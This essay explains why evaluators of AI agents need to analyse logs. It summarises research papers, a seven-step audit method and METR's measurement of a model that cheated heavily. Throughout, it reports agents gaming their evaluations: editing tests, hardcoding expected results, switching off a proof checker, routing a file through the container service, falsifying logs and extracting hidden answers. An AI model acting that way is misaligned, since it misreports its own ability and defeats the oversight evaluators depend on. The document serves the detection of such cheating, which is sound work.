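Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want evaluators to examine traces routinely, not only when a result looks odd. People use benchmark scores to infer that an agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. A pass or a fail is weak evidence for all three, because an agent can pass by copying an answer, fail because the harness lacked a tool, or take a harmful step on the way to a correct result.

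Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that some successful solutions would fail after a small change. They are replying to the objection that "a win is a win", so an unexpected route to success is still a sign of ability. Their reply works well for the calendar patch that handles only February 2024, but poorly for the patch that calls a standard library function. An evaluator has to look at what the agent did to tell these cases apart.

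Traces can also show that a benchmark is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written airline policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

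The team started its search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so removing the faulty ones was likely to raise the average. But it checked every task by hand, and a separate team at Amazon had flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest of these trace reviews in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, and used models to review 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent found the benchmark's own answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to get past the tests.

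Eight cases would barely change a score. A more serious problem was that a ready-made agent for the airline benchmark had real test examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found this in the logs after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Outcome scoring can't show how serious such a mistake is, because an agent that leaks a customer's card details scores zero, just like one that declines to answer.

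Some of the findings count against the idea that agents succeed by acting hastily. Agents that explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. On two benchmarks, more than 60% of failed runs broke an explicit instruction in the final answer. These are correlations, and an agent whose run is going well may have more results to check.

Kapoor and colleagues tested their reviewer only on a sample of the logs it had flagged, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

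### What to record beforehand

An auditor can't retrieve information that nobody logged. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into what the agent started with, what happened at each step, and what the grader received and decided. The table uses the same division and adds some records that mattered in the earlier examples.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| All instructions, including the harness's own prompts and later messages | Whether the agent had permission |
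| Model, date, settings, tools and limits | Whether the set-up could explain a failure |
| Every action, result and error, in order | What the agent did and what it had already seen |
| Anything the harness deleted or summarised | Whether the agent could still see a rule when it broke it |
| The files that reached the verifier | Whether tampering could have affected the score |
| The verifier's rubric, decision and source of the reward | Why the run passed |

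The date matters because, as Kapoor and colleagues found, some providers change the model behind a name without notice.

Benchmarks often omit the last two records. Zheng and colleagues, whose system BenchShield collects records from a benchmark's infrastructure, found reward hacking in 314 of their 456 hand-labelled runs. The benchmark's ordinary records were almost never enough to establish whether an attempt had affected the reward. The 69% rate doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the runs from a much larger collection and included some in which the agent had instructions to cheat.

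One agent working on a mathematical proof tampered with its task in two ways. It edited stored build files, but those edits never entered its submission. It also added a setting to the submitted proof that switched off part of the proof checker, and an invalid proof got full marks. Both acts appear in the transcript, so an auditor has to know what the verifier received to tell which one earned the reward.

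BenchShield uses four verdicts. "Checked" means the run passed the system's checks. "VectorExposed" means the task had an opening, but nothing shows that the agent used it. "AgentViolation" means the agent used or tried to use a forbidden route, and "Inconclusive" means the evidence is missing or contradictory. In a test on 50 honest runs of tasks with openings, the system correctly reported an unused opening in 37, left 10 undecided and wrongly reported a violation in 3. Without the "Inconclusive" verdict, the system would have had to classify those 10 runs as clean or as violations without enough evidence.

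### Records the agent cannot change

An agent that can write to the folder that holds its log might falsify the log, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did with their records, or delete it by accident while freeing up disk space. In both cases, the auditor may see a tidy record and have no reason to doubt it.

It is better for software outside the agent's environment to write the log as events happen, and to give the agent no permission to change it. The evaluator can also separately store a checksum, a short code calculated from the log's contents. If someone later alters the log, its checksum will no longer match the stored one. The agent's own notes are still worth keeping, because the auditor can compare them with the protected log.

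An auditor needs to test whether something is outside an agent's reach rather than assume it is. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent couldn't write to the folder for graded answers, so it found the service that manages its container (the sealed-off environment it was running in) and got that service to place the file there. The verifier later rejected the file, and the agent earned nothing. No file in the task mentioned this service, so an auditor who inspected only the task would not have known about the route.

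Running the verifier in its own environment also prevents some shortcuts. For weaknesses such as answers the agent can read and tests it can edit, Zheng and colleagues estimate that this would have blocked the shortcuts agents used in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. It would not fix a verifier that treats a crash as a pass, or one whose tests don't capture what the task was for.

### The seven steps

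*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for answering questions using logs. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and several other organisations. The table summarises their advice.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | A broad question and the details of the evaluation | A reason for the audit | Not knowing how the task was scored or what the agent was told |
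| 2. Prepare the database | Raw logs | Searchable runs in one format, with scores attached | Dropping runs without asking how that affects the result |
| 3. Explore the logs | The database | Notes on recurring patterns | Skipping the reading, or treating a few examples as proof |
| 4. Refine the question | The notes | A measurable question and signs to look for | Blaming the agent for a fault in the environment |
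| 5. Develop a scanner | The signs and a small batch of runs | A search pattern or rubric | Fitting the rubric too closely to cases already read |
| 6. Validate the scanner | The scanner's labels and human labels | An estimate of its errors | Checking only the runs it flagged |
| 7. Use the results | Validated labels and the original scores | A rate, a list of runs to investigate or a repaired task | Generalising from anecdotes |

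Suppose a company runs a coding agent 20 times on each of 50 software bugs, with instructions to fix the bug and leave the tests alone. The agent passes in 600 of the 1,000 runs, and the company asks an auditor whether the agent solved the task as intended in those runs.

The audit's purpose is to find out whether the company can trust the 60% success rate, and this determines how good the evidence has to be. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when an auditor is looking for something rare and dangerous, such as a deleted database, the main concern is missing a case, since a person can weed out false alarms by hand. To estimate a rate, the auditor has to account for both missed cases and false alarms.

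The auditor then converts the runs to one format and attaches the score, the tests and a reference fix to each. Marking runs that have lost their final files is safer than deleting them, because tampering may have caused the loss, and deleting those runs would then remove some of the shortcuts from the sample.

The next step is to read the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest mixing a random sample with runs that look odd, such as passes with suspiciously few steps, or passes on hard tasks by an agent that failed easier ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them, but that would miss most of the reward hacking in runs like Zheng and colleagues'. The auditor in this example reads complete runs and notices edited tests, special cases for tested values and fixes copied from the project's history. The auditor also finds that one task's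 description asks the agent to update a test.

The auditor can now ask more exactly in how many passing runs the agent changed a test without permission, wrote code that works only for the tested values, or copied an existing fix. The question includes "without permission" because of the task with the unusual description. The question is now only about what the agent did, so the auditor can answer it without deciding what the agent understood.

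A search pattern can find the edited tests, but finding the other two signs takes a model with a rubric. The rubric should define each label, give examples that do and don't qualify, and include the intended solution. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the model quote the relevant lines and explain its decision before choosing a label, since models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Some start doing the agent's task instead of grading the transcript.

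Suppose the finished scanner flags 90 of the 600 passing runs. Two people read 60 of the flagged runs and 100 of the other 510, in random order and without seeing the scanner's labels. They confirm 48 of the 60 as shortcuts and find 4 more among the 100. The estimated total is:

90 × (48 ÷ 60) + 510 × (4 ÷ 100) = 72 + 20.4 ≈ 92

An auditor who checked only the flagged runs would have reported 72 shortcuts. The estimate of 20 missed shortcuts is uncertain because it is based on four cases. The true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 50, which gives a total of roughly 80 to 120.

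If the company counts 92 of the passes as failures, the success rate falls from 60% to about 51%. It can also check which tasks the shortcuts occur in. If most come from five tasks, it can repair those tasks and run them again.

In Dubois and colleagues' example, a keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers built a model scanner, which had an F1 score of 0.998. Shortcuts are probably harder to find, because a refusal is fairly obvious. One researcher labelled the whole validation set, and the team changed a definition after seeing the results, then compared the scanner with the same set again. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on runs that were not used to refine the rubric. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the current advice comes from informal experience, and that nobody knows how large a validation set should be.

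### Cost, privacy and biased reviewers

Reviewing a long transcript usually involves processing far fewer tokens than running the agent did, because the agent's model processes its history again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent's model processes about 5 million tokens over the run. A reviewer that reads the finished transcript three times processes 300,000, or about 6% as many. Review with a good model can still be expensive, and the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens, because providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed.

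Thorough audits can cost more than the runs themselves. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, while a full BenchShield audit costs $5 to $10. Most evaluators will have to use cheap checks on every run and do full audits on only a sample. BenchShield's basic check of the infrastructure records is suitable for every run because it takes less than two minutes and doesn't call a model.

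Privacy is harder to deal with. Logs can contain customers' data and trade secrets, and publishing them may put a benchmark's answers into the training data of future models. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. That works well for benchmarks with simulated customers, but in real work the identifying details may also be the evidence. If a company removed all the dates from the trace of the sales report script, an auditor could no longer tell that the saved totals were a day old.

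Controlled access also gives whoever grants it power over the audit. For example, OpenAI limited how much the Hugging Face investigators could quote. An auditor who accepts such terms should publish them with the findings.

Dubois and colleagues warn that model reviewers can favour longer outputs and outputs written by themselves or similar models. An auditor can use reviewers from different developers and compare each one's judgements with human labels. A new reviewer needs to be validated separately, even if the rubric stays the same.

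Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be a good reviewer even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than doing the task. Their results give this some support. When they asked GPT-5 which of the 50 airline tasks were faulty, it found 23 of the 25 they had identified by hand, but it also flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 others. Either model would be useful for deciding what a person should read first, but a person should make the final decision about each task.

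The people arguing for trace analysis have a stake in it. Several co-wrote more than one of these papers, and some work for organisations that build the software. But an evaluator who has the logs can test their main claim with little effort by reading a few dozen passing runs.

### How one choice changed METR's result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, and the longest take a person a whole day.

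METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes |
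|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would have failed without cheating |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well as in its honest runs |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating is a valid way to do the task |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In the invented audit, the same three choices give success rates of 51%, 56% and 60%. Sol's estimates vary much more partly because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of these. The two higher estimates are also far longer than a day, so they are extrapolations from shorter tasks.

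The choice affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, but it would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default for a measure of honest work, but it can underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved without cheating. To learn how often this happened, METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different figures.

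OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A reporting checklist

METR published all three results, so readers can see how much depends on the counting rule. An auditor who makes a claim about understanding should be equally open about which parts are observation and which are interpretation. The example entries come from the invented audit and follow one run in which the agent edited a test at step 60, after the harness had deleted the early messages.

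| Part of the report | What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: runs | How many there were, how the auditor chose them and what is missing | All 600 passing runs, from 1,000 runs on 50 tasks |
| Observed: set-up | Model, date, harness, instructions and limits | The user told the agent to leave the tests alone; the harness deletes old messages |
| Observed: conduct | What the agent did, and whether it affected the score | At step 60, the agent changed a test; the verifier used the changed test and passed the run |
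| Observed: count | Runs flagged, runs people read, and an estimate with its range | 90 flagged, 160 read, about 92 shortcuts (roughly 80 to 120) |
| Observed: score | The result under each way of counting shortcuts | 51% as failures, 56% left out, 60% as successes |
| Inferred: understanding | Which part of understanding is in doubt, and the evidence | The agent may have known the limit and ignored it, since it repeated the instruction at step 2 |
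| Inferred: other explanations | What else would leave the same trace | The agent may no longer have had the instruction, because the harness had deleted it by step 60 |
| Still to test | A change that would separate the explanations, and what each one predicts | Restart from step 59, 20 times as before and 20 times with the instruction restored; edits should become much rarer if the agent had lost the rule, and stay common if it was ignoring it |
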